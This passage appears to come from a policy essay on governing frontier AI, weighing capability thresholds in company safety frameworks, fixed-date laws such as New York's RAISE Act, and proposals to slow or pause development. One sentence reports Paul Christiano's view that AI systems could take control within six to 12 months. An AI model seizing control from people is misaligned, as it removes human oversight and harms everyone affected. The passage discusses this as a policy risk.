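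They recommend using thresholds to prompt a review instead. A review is easier to promise than a pause, though also easier to ignore. For example, they say governments should reconsider any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of its AI development work that Claude "leads" was 26% in September, about half the second threshold, though "leads" and "substantially automates" may not mean the same thing.

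A threshold protects people only if a test detects the ability in time, the safeguard is ready, and someone is willing to use it despite the drawbacks. Anthropic had trouble with the tests as early as 2024. Its policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Training compute has recently grown about 4.1 times a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about 15 months, or less if better algorithms also count. But Anthropic reported that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

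Another, more basic objection is that a threshold permits everything up to the point where danger begins. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on LessWrong, recommends that countries agree on what to do if AI shows certain dangerous abilities. A reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to be able to stop there. A company may reach the threshold while developing models as fast as it can, with investors expecting the next one. If the tests are late or the ability increases suddenly, the company will already have passed the threshold.

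Defenders reply that these policies were meant to improve through use. Carnegie Endowment (2024) compares them to software, where a company releases an early version, notices problems and fixes them. In an industry that moves this fast, waiting for a well-researched policy might mean having none when it is needed. This is a good reason to begin with imperfect thresholds, but it assumes that the early mistakes will be small enough to learn from. The article also warns companies not to confuse this trial-and-error approach with the risk management found in mature industries.

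Defenders can also cite Anthropic, which says that its policy led it to develop better ways of blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it introduced them in May 2025 without great cost to its business. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI similarly began to restrict work on Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. Because tests are imperfect, this caution is sensible as long as the safeguards are cheap. It has been much less effective at persuading others, because a company that is unsure about its own model has a weak case for asking its competitors to stop.

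### Rules that start on a fixed date

A legal start date avoids the measurement problem, since nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's duties begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk AI and in August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

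| Rule | Start | If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | six months before |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | December 2027 | five months after |
| Audits in Illinois | 2028 | at least six months after |

Lifland and colleagues' calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. On the earliest date, New York's law would have been in force for only a month. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is right, all three rules will have been in force for more than 20 years, and legislators will have had many chances to improve them.

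The European date has limited relevance to this comparison because the high-risk duties mainly concern particular uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Separate parts of the same law cover the most capable general models. The date still shows how legislators treat time. The EU originally set the duties for August 2026, then postponed them by 16 months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during the postponement.

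A law can also set a date by which developers must have a safety framework, while thresholds in the framework determine what happens when a model becomes dangerous. According to Anthropic, New York, California and the EU have begun to require developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Such laws make it harder for a company to have no plan, but if the company chooses its own thresholds, any weaknesses in them also weaken the law.

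State laws may not last either. According to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. thezvi, who included Calvin's list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would replace so much state law.

### Changing the pace

All these plans take the speed of AI development as given. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that companies and governments should control that speed, which supporters call pacing the frontier, and he has asked for "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

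When he published the essay in November, Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so no pledge required the delay. This supports the view that a company can act responsibly without a binding pledge, but Anthropic can also end such a delay whenever it likes.

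Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model. Outside evaluators would work at the companies with access similar to that of employees, and regulators could block a release or stop training. The law would also limit the use of AI to improve itself and control the overall pace of development.

Some people want a complete pause in AI development. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months. According to thezvi, Christiano wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better.

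One of the two main arguments against a slowdown is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Shah and colleagues point out that a company could easily prevent harm from AGI by never building it, but that the world would then lose better medicine, faster scientific progress and higher living standards. A one-year delay would sacrifice far less than never building AGI, but it would still hurt anyone who needs a treatment that AI would have helped to discover.

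The other argument is about competition. Sarma and colleagues want steady support for American AI research partly so that the United States does not fall behind more consistent rivals. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause pledge. Calvin also quotes the company as saying "you can't do safety from second place", and lists its $500 billion in deals for computing power among the signs that it is still racing. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model.

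The size of the lead limits how much time a slowdown could gain. Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than either gap, but a company that waited a year or two alone would have to expect others to overtake it.

American companies acting together would have more time, but not as much as Amodei wants. If they stopped completely and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the lead would disappear in six to 12 months. If they worked at half speed, the lead would last 12 to 24 months, but they would make six to 12 months of normal progress in that time, so the slowdown would still gain only six to 12 months. Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend on copying American advances. Otherwise, gaining an extra year or two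 would require an agreement with China or a willingness to fall behind.

People who want more time also have to decide when a slowdown should end. Amodei speaks of an "extra year or two," while Christiano would wait until alignment and security had improved. A two-year pause would end too soon if researchers needed five years to make AI safe. Ending the pause only when a condition is met avoids this error, but someone has to decide whether developers have met it, and companies that have waited for years will have a strong incentive to say they have.
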